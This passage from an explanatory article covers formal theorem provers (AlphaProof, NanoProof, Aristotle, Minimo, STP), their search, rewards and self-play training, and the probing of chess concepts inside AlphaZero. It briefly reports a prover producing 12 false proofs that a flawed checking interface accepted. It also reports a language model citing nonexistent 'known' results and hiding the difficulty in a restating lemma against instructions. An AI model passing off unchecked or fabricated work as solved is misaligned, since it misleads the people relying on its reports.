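The list of tactics at a state can also grow. If the search keeps coming back to a state, the network writes another batch for it. The rule is to do so whenever

n ≤ C · N^α

where n is the number of batches so far, N is the number of visits, and C and α are constants. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rebuilt an AlphaProof-style prover and set C to 0.1 and α to 0.6. With those settings, the second batch comes after 47 visits and the third after 148. The search broadens only where it already spends much of its time.

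Every part of a split goal needs a proof, so at a split the search reverses its usual preference, replacing Q with 1 − Q, and works on the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. If that subgoal has no proof, any work on the others is wasted. The search also passes the lowest subgoal value back up the tree, where AlphaZero would pass back an average.

### What the return rule rewards

Suppose a tactic splits a goal into two parts that need 3 and 5 more tactics. AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so the splitting step costs 1, the longer branch costs 5, and the return is −6. If AlphaProof added up all the steps, the return would be −(1 + 3 + 5) = −9. The difference matters when there are other ways to prove the same goal:

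| Way to finish the proof | Longest branch only | Sum of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Split into parts of 3 and 5 | −6 | −9 |
| Split into parts of 4 and 4 | −5 | −9 |
| No split, 8 tactics in a row | −8 | −8 |

Summing would rank the proof without a split first, because it has the fewest tactics, and would rank the two splits equally. AlphaProof's rule puts the even split first and the unsplit proof last, so it favours balanced splits even when they make the whole proof longer. It also doesn't penalise some wasted tactics. The three-tactic branch could grow to five tactics and the return of the whole proof would still be −6.

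AlphaProof learns only from attempts that succeed. Its policy is trained to reproduce the tactics in the finished proofs, and its value function is trained to predict the return from each state in them. The reward's preference for short branches acts through the value function, which steers the search towards states that look nearly finished. Proofs with short branches therefore tend to turn up first and become the next training data, although nothing in the training directly penalises a tactic for making a proof longer. AlphaZero, in contrast, also learns from the games it loses, and its policy learns how the search divided its visits among all the moves.

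### Proofs, disproofs and the results of training

For each attempt, a scheduler picks a statement and chooses at random whether the program will try to prove it or disprove it. Disproving a statement means proving its negation. For example, the program can disprove the claim that n² is greater than n for every natural number n by showing that it fails for n = 1. If the program could only try to prove this claim, it would time out repeatedly and learn nothing. The disproof gives it Lean-checked steps to learn from.

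The scheduler drops statements that the program has disproved. It gives priority to new statements and to those that the program solves only some of the time. After failures, it allows a longer search, up to a limit. Nine tenths of the examples in each training batch come from the program's own proofs and disproofs, and the rest come from human proofs.

The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for 20 days. Hubert and colleagues then tested the program on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). With search alone, it solved 33.2% of them using an average of two minutes on one TPU per problem, and 43.7% using 12 hours, which is 360 times as much computation.

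Training helped more than longer searches. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search. As in chess, the network had learned to do part of what the search used to do. This makes the program more efficient but probably harder to study, because a shorter search leaves a shorter record of rejected alternatives and more of the explanation lies in the network's weights.

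### Where formal provers stand in late 2026

Kripner and Straka, working outside Google, used AlphaProof's design to build NanoProof and released its full code, data and weights. The model has a billion parameters, and its reward is minus the depth of the proof tree. It practised for 45 hours on four accelerators and solves 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. AlphaProof solves 96.3% with two TPU-minutes per problem, but NanoProof used less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total computation. Kripner and Straka write that NanoProof is not yet strong enough for Olympiad problems.

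NanoProof also had a problem with its reward. The interface that ran its tactics did not originally pass each step to Lean's kernel, and the program produced 12 false proofs that the interface accepted. NanoProof now uses a repaired interface and checks every finished proof separately in Lean.

Harmonic's Aristotle adds informal reasoning to this kind of search. A language model first writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean (Harmonic Team, *Aristotle*, 2025). The search then tries to prove the lemmas, also starting with the hardest subgoal. If the theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones to fill the gaps. Aristotle produced formal solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad.

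Aristotle has since been used on research mathematics, with mixed results. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it has formalized solutions to open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. But *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle failed to formalize either of two whole research papers after tens of hours. The paper's own system, designed for such long tasks, completed all seven of the main theorems.

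*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which a general language model uses AlphaProof as a tool. The language model, Gemini, writes a proof sketch in Lean with gaps, which AlphaProof tries to fill. Lean can only check whether a sketch is complete, so a cheaper model ranks the incomplete ones to show which are worth developing.

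One of the problems concerned the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The task was to determine whether these sums make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to any large bound. AlphaProof filled three of the four gaps in Gemini's sketch but failed on the central one. Gemini then broke that gap into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all, which completed a proof that the sums do not make up such a share.

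AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). When it failed, the language model had often moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the problem, even when instructed not to, or had relied on "known" results that did not exist. Lean does not accept a proof with gaps, so neither kind of failure could be mistaken for a success.

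Tsoukalas and colleagues reran the nine solved Erdős problems without AlphaProof, using a basic agent in which Gemini writes Lean code and corrects it from the error messages. The agent solved all nine, although the harder ones cost more. They did not run it on the other 344 problems, so we don't know whether it would have solved the same nine or different ones if it had tried the full set. They still see a shift from specially trained provers to simple loops like this one as language models improve.

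General models have also caught up on competition problems. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, gave an openly available language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, access to Lean but no special training. It proved 670 of the problems for an average of $0.17 each. It found 85.7% of the proofs in its first run and most of the others after restarting from its saved work. AlphaProof's search had solved 39.4% of a 189-problem subset of the benchmark, using 12 TPU-hours per problem.

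As of November 13, 2026, Ganguly and colleagues list six other systems that have solved the entire benchmark, one of them after its developers repaired two of the problem statements. Costs vary widely. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports an average of about $74 per problem for the company's system, which had solved all 672 problems by August.

Such scores on old competition problems may partly reflect memorization. Kripner and Straka point out that if developers have not disclosed a model's training text, nobody can check it for benchmark problems. This is less of a concern for the results on open conjectures.

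Learning from reward is still important. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as language models that improved at reasoning through large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of this learning now happens while the general model is being trained, with or without Lean, and the team building the prover can start from that trained model.

Provers have solved nearly all of PutnamBench, so harder tests are taking its place. Axiom Math's prover leads Lean's public leaderboard for difficult formalization problems, with 264 solved. Ganguly and colleagues also tried their system on graduate-level problems about random processes. It proved 97.4% of those it could state with existing definitions, mainly from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It proved 72.3% of those that had to assume the properties of their objects because Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions. Since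 93 of its 96 failures were problems of this second kind, gaps in the library may now limit provers more than weaknesses in their search.

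## Where the practice problems come from and how much human knowledge enters

Self-play gives a chess program an opponent that improves along with it, but a theorem does not get harder as the prover improves. A prover that works through a fixed list of statements soon proves the easy ones every time, which adds nothing new to its training data, and keeps failing on the rest.

Those failures can use up nearly all the computation. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) report that one prover generated 2.5 million proofs for the 79,000 statements it had not yet proved in a large problem collection, and 131 were correct. With so few successes to learn from, a prover needs another way to keep its problems at the right difficulty.

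### Eighty million statements from a million problems

AlphaProof practises mainly on problems that people wrote in ordinary language and a language model translated into Lean, a process called autoformalization. Hubert and colleagues started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, about 50 of them with an explanation of each step. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write more explanations in the same style and trained a version of Gemini on the results.

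To get more examples, the researchers had this model translate problems that an expert had already translated. A version of AlphaProof that used less compute then tried to prove that the two translations were equivalent. If it succeeded, they added the new translation to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. Comparing the texts would not have worked as well, because two correct translations can look quite different.

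Before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 sample Olympiad problems with one attempt at each. Its accuracy was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, probably because combinatorics problems often describe a game or an arrangement that has no ready-made counterpart in Lean.

Hubert and colleagues ran successive versions of the translator on about a million problems and kept several translations of each, which produced around 80 million Lean statements. The work took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than AlphaProof's main training.

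Many of these statements must be mistranslations, but that matters less for practice than one might expect. Suppose a problem is about positive whole numbers and the translator forgets to say "positive":

```
∀ n : ℕ, (n - 1) + 1 = n
```

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. For n = 0 the left side is therefore 1, and the statement is false, but AlphaProof can still learn from disproving it. A mistranslation that happens to be true is simply a different theorem to prove. (Some become provable for a trivial reason, which makes them poor practice and worse tests.)

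Dong and Ma's prover tried only to prove statements, not to disprove them. Most of the statements came from LeanWorkbook, a public collection of about 89,000 machine-translated statements. When Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved ones by hand, 16 were faithful translations, but 13 were unprovable, for example because the original problem had left out an assumption.

### How the matchmaker chooses

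AlphaProof's scheduler, which Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker, chooses among the 80 million statements according to these priorities:

| State of the statement | Priority |
|---|---|
| New, tried fewer than 8 times, or solved only sometimes | 1 |
| Still unsolved after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

A first attempt gets 250 simulations, and each recent failure multiplies that budget by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000. The budget is about 880 after eight failures and reaches the limit after 27.

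These settings keep much of the practice near the limit of what the prover can do. But the matchmaker can only choose among statements already in the collection, and by the end of training AlphaProof had proved or disproved nearly all of them.

### Training on variants of a single problem

When a long search can't solve a problem, AlphaProof can create variants of it and train on those, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. If the original problem asks for all functions with a certain property, a variant might ask only for the value of such a function at 0, or add the assumption that the function is increasing.

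Gemini writes most of the variants, guided by 791 example pairs, which include simplifications, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. A separate program makes small systematic changes to the assumptions or the goal. Variants that look promising, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. This gives hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for one problem. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original until it proves the original or runs out of time.

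This method solved 53.9% of the past Olympiad problems with 50 TPU-days per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days. Search alone had solved 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours, a thousandth of the larger budget, so the improvement reflects much more computation as well as practice.

We can roughly allow for this by comparing the gain from each tenfold increase in computation. Search gained about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours, and test-time training gained 4 to 5 at larger budgets. A plain search may well have slowed down at those budgets, but measuring how much of the gain came from the variants would require a plain search of the same size.

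The method also worked far better in some subjects than in others. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. This may be partly because the translator was weak in combinatorics, which probably left AlphaProof with fewer good practice problems in that subject.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

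Hubert and colleagues stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. They then used test-time training on the new problems. AlphaProof proved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, taking two to three days on each. One of the three was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

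A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds once it had a formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Together, the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

People translated the five problems meant for AlphaProof into Lean. The judges accepted this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the formal problems, and Hubert and colleagues compare the translation to giving contestants the problems in their native language. That comparison is a little generous, because formalizing one combinatorics problem evidently took some mathematical work. The experts' first attempts failed, and after a day they still had no formal version. In a side experiment,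 however, the automatic translator correctly formalized all three problems that AlphaProof later proved.

AlphaProof also relied on Gemini to propose answers. Four of the five problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that ...", and the statement to be proved in Lean must include that answer. Gemini, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidates for each problem, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth, the hardest.

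### Minimo: inventing theorems from axioms

Test-time training still needs a person to choose the target. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tried to do without human-written problems entirely. Their program, Minimo, gets only the axioms of one field (propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, or group theory). A single transformer proposes conjectures and guides the search for their proofs.

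The transformer starts with random weights, so on its own it would produce meaningless strings. Minimo restricts it to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. After "2 + 1 =", for example, the next symbol must begin an expression for a number. The conjectures are therefore well-formed from the first round, although many are false.

In each round, Minimo writes 200 conjectures and tries to prove them. To judge how hard a proved conjecture was, it calculates how likely the current policy was to produce the proof. If the policy gave the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole proof had a probability of 0.01. Minimo labels the least likely tenth of the proofs "hard" and the most likely half "trivial", and the transformer learns to write conjectures that fit a given label. Because "hard" means hard for the current policy, the standard rises as the prover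 improves. This is probably the closest equivalent in mathematics to an equally strong opponent in chess.

At first, Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of its conjectures. When a search fails, Minimo looks for other statements that the search proved. For instance, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal, removes the irrelevant steps, and trains on the result. A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements. When Poesia and colleagues turned this method off, Minimo ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

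Over five rounds, the average proof of a group theory conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Minimo also got better at proving 45 theorems that people had chosen and it had never practised on: 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version could prove by induction that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1. So what it learned from invented problems carries over to human mathematics, at least at this elementary level.

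The conjectures themselves were less impressive. The one with the longest proof in group theory, where e is the element that leaves every other element unchanged, says that for every g,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so both sides equal e. The statement is long but not deep. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to Minimo's lack of a library. Minimo proves every theorem from the axioms and can't save a result to build on later. The easiest way for it to make a problem harder is to make the statement longer.

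*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes a program that also starts from axioms and inference rules, but builds a library by regularly picking out useful theorems and reusing them as lemmas. The program found tens of thousands of theorems and proved human-written benchmark problems. Language models also got better at proving theorems when they had access to its discoveries, which suggests that at least some of these theorems are useful outside the program.

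### The Self-play Theorem Prover

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) applies the same idea to Lean, starting from a language model that can already write proofs. The model acts as both conjecturer and prover. As conjecturer, it gets a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. As prover, it tries 32 times to prove each new statement and each unproved statement from LeanWorkbook.

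The conjecturer learns from statements that the prover can only just manage. If p is the share of successful attempts, a statement qualifies when

0 < p ≤ 1/4

which means between one and eight successes out of 32. A statement that the prover never proves might be false, and one that it usually proves is too easy. The proof also has to use the given lemma, so the conjecturer can't wander off to an unrelated topic.

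Dong and Ma added two more rules. One discards the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratio of shortest proof length to statement length, since a long statement with a short proof is likely to be artificially complicated. The other gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements, so that the conjecturer keeps covering the same range of topics.

One theorem it started from says that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² when x is between 0 and 1. From this it produced

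1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1

which is a natural generalization that needs similar techniques. Another of its conjectures says that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is in fact always 0, so a mathematician would hardly state it this way, though Dong and Ma think that it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from a system that alternated between attempting the given problems and training on its successes. For a fairer comparison, Dong and Ma continued training the same partly trained model with and without a conjecturer in another proof assistant, Isabelle. The model improved faster with the conjecturer. When only 131 of 2.5 million attempted proofs of the remaining human-written problems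 had succeeded, the prover could prove at least 47% of the conjecturer's problems.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a third role, a "Guide" that gives less weight to messy or needlessly complex conjectures. With enough training, a prover with 7 billion weights outperformed a related model with 671 billion weights that was given four attempts per problem. The paper also reports that the loop can stall if the prover's attempts become too similar to one another. The prover then tends to solve a conjecture either every time or never, which leaves few conjectures in between and gives the conjecturer little to learn from.

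### When a conjecturer and prover keep improving

These experiments ran for a limited number of rounds, so they don't show whether such a pair could continue indefinitely. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which it could.

In this analysis, theorems are points in a network, and two theorems are connected if every prover of the kind under study has a similar chance of proving either. If a prover can prove a theorem at least half the time, and its success rate differs by at most a quarter between connected theorems, it will prove each neighbouring theorem at least a quarter of the time. A few attempts are usually enough to find a proof, and training on that proof is assumed to raise the success rate back to a half for nearly all the new theorems. The prover can then move on to their neighbours.

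How fast its knowledge grows depends on how many connections lead outwards. Take any finite set A of theorems and count the connections at each of them. Chen and Li require that

connections leaving A ≥ (total connections at theorems in A) / κ

for some fixed number κ, however large A becomes. An endless chain of theorems fails this test. Ten theorems in a row have 20 connections between them, counted this way, and only two lead out. For a thousand in a row it is still only two, out of 2,000. An endlessly branching tree in which every theorem has three neighbours passes with κ = 3, because more than a third of the connections always lead out.

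If the condition holds, the number of theorems that the prover knows after t rounds is at least

C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

where C depends on the starting theorems and ε is the share of training theorems that the prover fails to learn properly in each round. For the tree with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed number grows by almost 10% per round. If ε rises above about 0.056, the formula no longer guarantees any growth.

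Nobody knows whether real mathematics has this structure. Chen and Li think it would be more interesting to study networks of dense clusters with few links between them. One cluster might contain ever more complicated arithmetic problems. A conjecturer that moves to neighbours at random can spend a very long time inside one cluster, where the prover keeps learning new theorems that all rest on nearly the same idea. This gives a more general reason for the drift seen in Minimo. If training counts only how many theorems the prover can prove, or how hard they are, the conjecturer can always supply small complications of known theorems, even when it finds no new ideas.

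Chen and Li instead propose measuring how many theorems lie within a few steps of a theorem the prover can already prove. Their improved conjecturer is more likely to choose neighbouring theorems that lead to new parts of the network. In an idealised network where each cluster has 100 theorems and each theorem has four links to other clusters, a random step leaves the cluster about 4% of the time, compared with about 80% for a step chosen by the improved conjecturer.

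The theory uses a simplified conjecturer that does not adapt to which problems are currently hard for the prover. It also works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" with "Y implies Z" to suggest that X implies Z, which is one of the most common ways of finding a new theorem.

### "Without human guidance"

Descriptions of programs that learn from reward often say that they learn "without human guidance". The phrase covers very different amounts of help:

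| System | Rules or axioms | Problems | Library | Human games or proofs | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules of chess | Only the starting position | None | None | None |
| rlCoP | Inference rules and the axioms in each problem | Up to 29,272 training problems from Mizar | Facts included in the problems | None | None |
| HOL Light system, version without human proofs | HOL Light's logic and a few tactics | Human-written theorem statements | About 10,000 available premises at an average step | None | None |
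| Minimo | Axioms and grammar of one field | None | None | None | None |
| AlphaProof | Lean's logic and tactics | About 1 million in ordinary language, plus 3,500 formalized by hand | Mathlib, plus about 100 added theorems | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics |

AlphaZero and Minimo come closest to learning from reward alone, but people still designed their networks, search and training. For Minimo, they also decided what counts as a hard problem. rlCoP used hand-designed features, and the HOL Light system used a hand-designed rule for suggesting premises.

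AlphaProof learned from human writing as well as from reward. Before it earned any reward, it was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, repeated about 50 times, and on predicting the next step in human proofs. Gemini, which was also trained on a great deal of human writing, then supplied the translations, the variants and the candidate answers at the Olympiad.

AlphaProof needs this head start because it has to write each tactic as text, and a network with random weights would almost never write one that Lean accepts. Minimo can start with random weights because its proof environment lists the available steps.

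Reward still accounts for much of what AlphaProof can do. Its solve rates rose steadily throughout the main training, and the store of its own proof steps held up to 60 million, 200 times the number it got from people. But its human sources make its strategies harder to interpret. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it can't have copied any concept its network shares with chess books from those games. When AlphaProof uses a familiar proof technique, it may have discovered it through trial and error or learned it from Mathlib.

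## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 preprint revised for publication in 2022, examines whether AlphaZero learned human ideas such as king safety without training on human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied the network at many stages of training, with the tree search switched off.

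### How a probe reads a concept

The researchers' main method was linear probing, which starts by turning a concept into a number that a program can calculate for any position. Material is an easy case. A pawn counts 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. If the player to move has a rook, a bishop and five pawns (13 points) and the opponent has a rook and six pawns (11 points), the material difference is +2.

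For harder concepts, McGrath and colleagues borrowed formulas from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, the 2016 version. Its king safety score depends partly on which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how well pawns shelter it. They used 93 Stockfish scores, counting separate versions for each side and phase of the game, and wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once.

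They then drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large database of human games, and sampled different positions from them: 100,000 for fitting the probes, 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for testing. They ran each position through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations at a chosen layer. Each layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all.

The probe is a weighted sum of these activations:

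estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Fitting it means choosing the weights w and the offset b to minimise

average squared error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄| + |b|)

where λ is a constant. The second part makes every weight costly, so most of them end up at zero and the probe relies on relatively few activations. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the concept for itself from the locations of the pieces, and then its success would say little about AlphaZero.

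The last step is to test the probe on new positions. The score is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose the true material differences in four positions are 2, 0, −3 and 5, and the probe estimates 1, 1, −2 and 4. Each estimate is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The average true value is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 34, so r² is 1 − 4/34, or about 0.88. A probe that always gave the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90% scores 0.8.

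A high probe score means little by itself, because the board already contains all the information about the position and the network can only make some of it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. They also tried to predict random labels, and those probes scored zero everywhere.

A probe could read each side's total material from the raw input, but it could read the difference between the totals only from the trained network, and better from the deeper layers. This is probably because a rough estimate is good enough for a total, which starts at 39 points and can fall almost to zero during a game, but not for the difference, which is often only a point or two. So the trained network seems to represent the balance of material in a compact form that the input lacks.

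### Which concepts the probes found

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at each saved stage of a training run of one million steps. This gave them a map for every concept of when it became readable and where in the network. Some of the results for the trained network were:

| Concept | What the probes found |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after layer 10, from 64,000 training steps on |
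| Can the player capture the opponent's queen? | High accuracy |
| Is the opponent threatening mate in one? | High accuracy, still rising in later layers |
| Stockfish's threat score | Fairly low, with a peak in the early layers |
| Stockfish's score for unequal combinations of pieces ("imbalance") | Readable in early layers but not in the last |
| Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop | Low even at its best |

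Many concepts were hard to detect in AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 training steps, after which they quickly became easier to detect. In the trained network, detection scores typically rose over the first ten of the 20 layers and then levelled off.

The probes did worst on pawn concepts, which may be partly because of the method. Suppose the network marks a queen that is under attack with a high activation on the queen's square. The probe then needs a weight for every square where a queen might stand, but the penalty removes the weights for squares where this rarely happens, so the probe misses some of the information in the network. This probably affects pawn concepts more, because there are usually more pawns than any other piece.

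Stockfish's threat score combines several kinds of threat, weighted by a judgement of how much each one matters. AlphaZero's network could detect every threat and still match the score poorly because it weighs them differently. This is plausible because the results for specific threats, such as capturing a queen, were good.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe's estimate was much better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so its network benefits more from accounting for the capture.

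A second training run gave very similar maps. Outside researchers could not check the results on AlphaZero itself, but Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the method on Leela networks that had the same design and had also learned by self-play. They tested eight concepts at 12 stages of training. The maps closely resembled AlphaZero's. Whether the player is in check became readable first, followed by threats to the queens.

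### How piece values emerge

Probes start from the activations. McGrath and colleagues also asked how well human concepts predict the network's *output*, its value v for a position. They calculated the concepts c₁, c₂ and so on directly from the board and fitted

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In the simplest version, the concepts are the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight came out as 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook, a rook would be worth five pawns to the network. With b at zero, an extra pawn would then give a value of about 0.20 and an extra rook about 0.76.

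The piece weights were meaningless at first and approached the conventional piece values after about 128,000 training steps. AlphaZero learned these values from which positions tend to lead to wins.

In a second version, McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material and space were the first to gain detectable weight, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed after 8,000 steps but became important only from about 32,000. Imbalance never mattered much, which fits with its absence from the network's last layer.

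### AlphaZero's openings and human history

The network's choice of opening moves changed abruptly soon after it learned the basics of material. For the first 25,000 steps, its policy gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. Over the next few tens of thousands of steps, it shifted strongly towards 1. e4 and 1. d4, which advance the king's or queen's pawn two squares. These are also the most popular first moves among people. The change for 1. e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

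McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings only once it had the concepts needed to judge the positions they lead to. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not show that learning the concepts caused the improvement in openings. The exact timing also depends on the training setup, such as how often the newest network replaces the one playing the practice games.

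AlphaZero's choice of first moves narrowed during training, while human choices became more varied over the centuries. Entropy measures this variety, and it is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits for an even choice among 20 moves. AlphaZero's policy fell from there to an average of 2.86 bits, about as much variety as an even choice among seven moves. Human games from 1400 to 1800 have an entropy of only 0.33 bits, because nearly all of them began with 1. e4. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy for top players had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among between three and four moves.

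This comparison has some weaknesses. The database has only 135 games from those first four centuries, and they come from relatively experienced players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner. The randomness in AlphaZero's practice games also keeps some probability on moves it would not choose in a match.

Separate training runs did not even agree with one another. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White attacks a knight with a bishop on the third move. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence. Four runs of AlphaZero gave these probabilities after a million steps:

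| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3...a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

Human experts long thought the Berlin slightly inferior, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. They now consider the two replies about equally good, and the disagreement between training runs supports that view. But each network settled firmly on one reply. A single network's strong preference can therefore be an accident of its training, and researchers need several runs before they treat such a preference as a discovery about chess.

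### Kramnik's commentary

Before he saw the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of the network from different stages of training, 100 for each pairing. He thought the version trained for 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely. It lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step version, which evaluated material well. The 64,000-step version was better at judging king safety and long-term sacrifices. The 128,000-step version predicted more reliably which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

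His order, material first and king safety later, matches the order in which the weights grew. Because he worked from the games alone, this match is some of the best evidence that changes inside the network correspond to changes in how it plays.

Kramnik also had the impression that the network learned tactical skill, such as winning a piece by force, before it learned to play quiet positions well. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the versions play 1,000 games from ten sharp openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, the network gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000, it gained 152 and 123. The gains were larger in the sharp openings, as Kramnik expected, but the differences are small, and McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

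### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Even if a probe can detect a concept in AlphaZero, AlphaZero may not use that concept to choose moves. The probe may also be detecting only something that usually occurs with the concept.

McGrath and colleagues recognise this problem and explain why changing the position doesn't easily solve it. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook. If you move the queen out of danger, the king is in check, so you have changed two concepts at once. Researchers can change the activations instead, but this may produce a combination that never occurs in real play, and they may learn little about the network's normal behaviour from its response.

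Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), measured how large the gap between reading and using can be. They worked with Stockfish's modern evaluation network, which is small enough to retrain many times. For each of six concepts they trained a version that never saw a position containing it, and had that version play 9,000 games against the normal one. The loss in strength indicates how useful the concept is:

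| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last result is for a concept that Pálsson and Björnsson made up to be useless. It is consistent with no loss, because the margins of error are 3 to 4 points.

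Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well in the normal network, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much. For the less useful concepts, probes did about as well on the network that had never seen an example as on the normal one, so a successful probe there is no evidence that the network learned anything specific about the concept. This makes some of AlphaZero's results harder to interpret. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that AlphaZero's network also represents the bishop pair, most clearly in the middle to late layers and late in training. The probe's score does not show how much this representation matters to AlphaZero's play.

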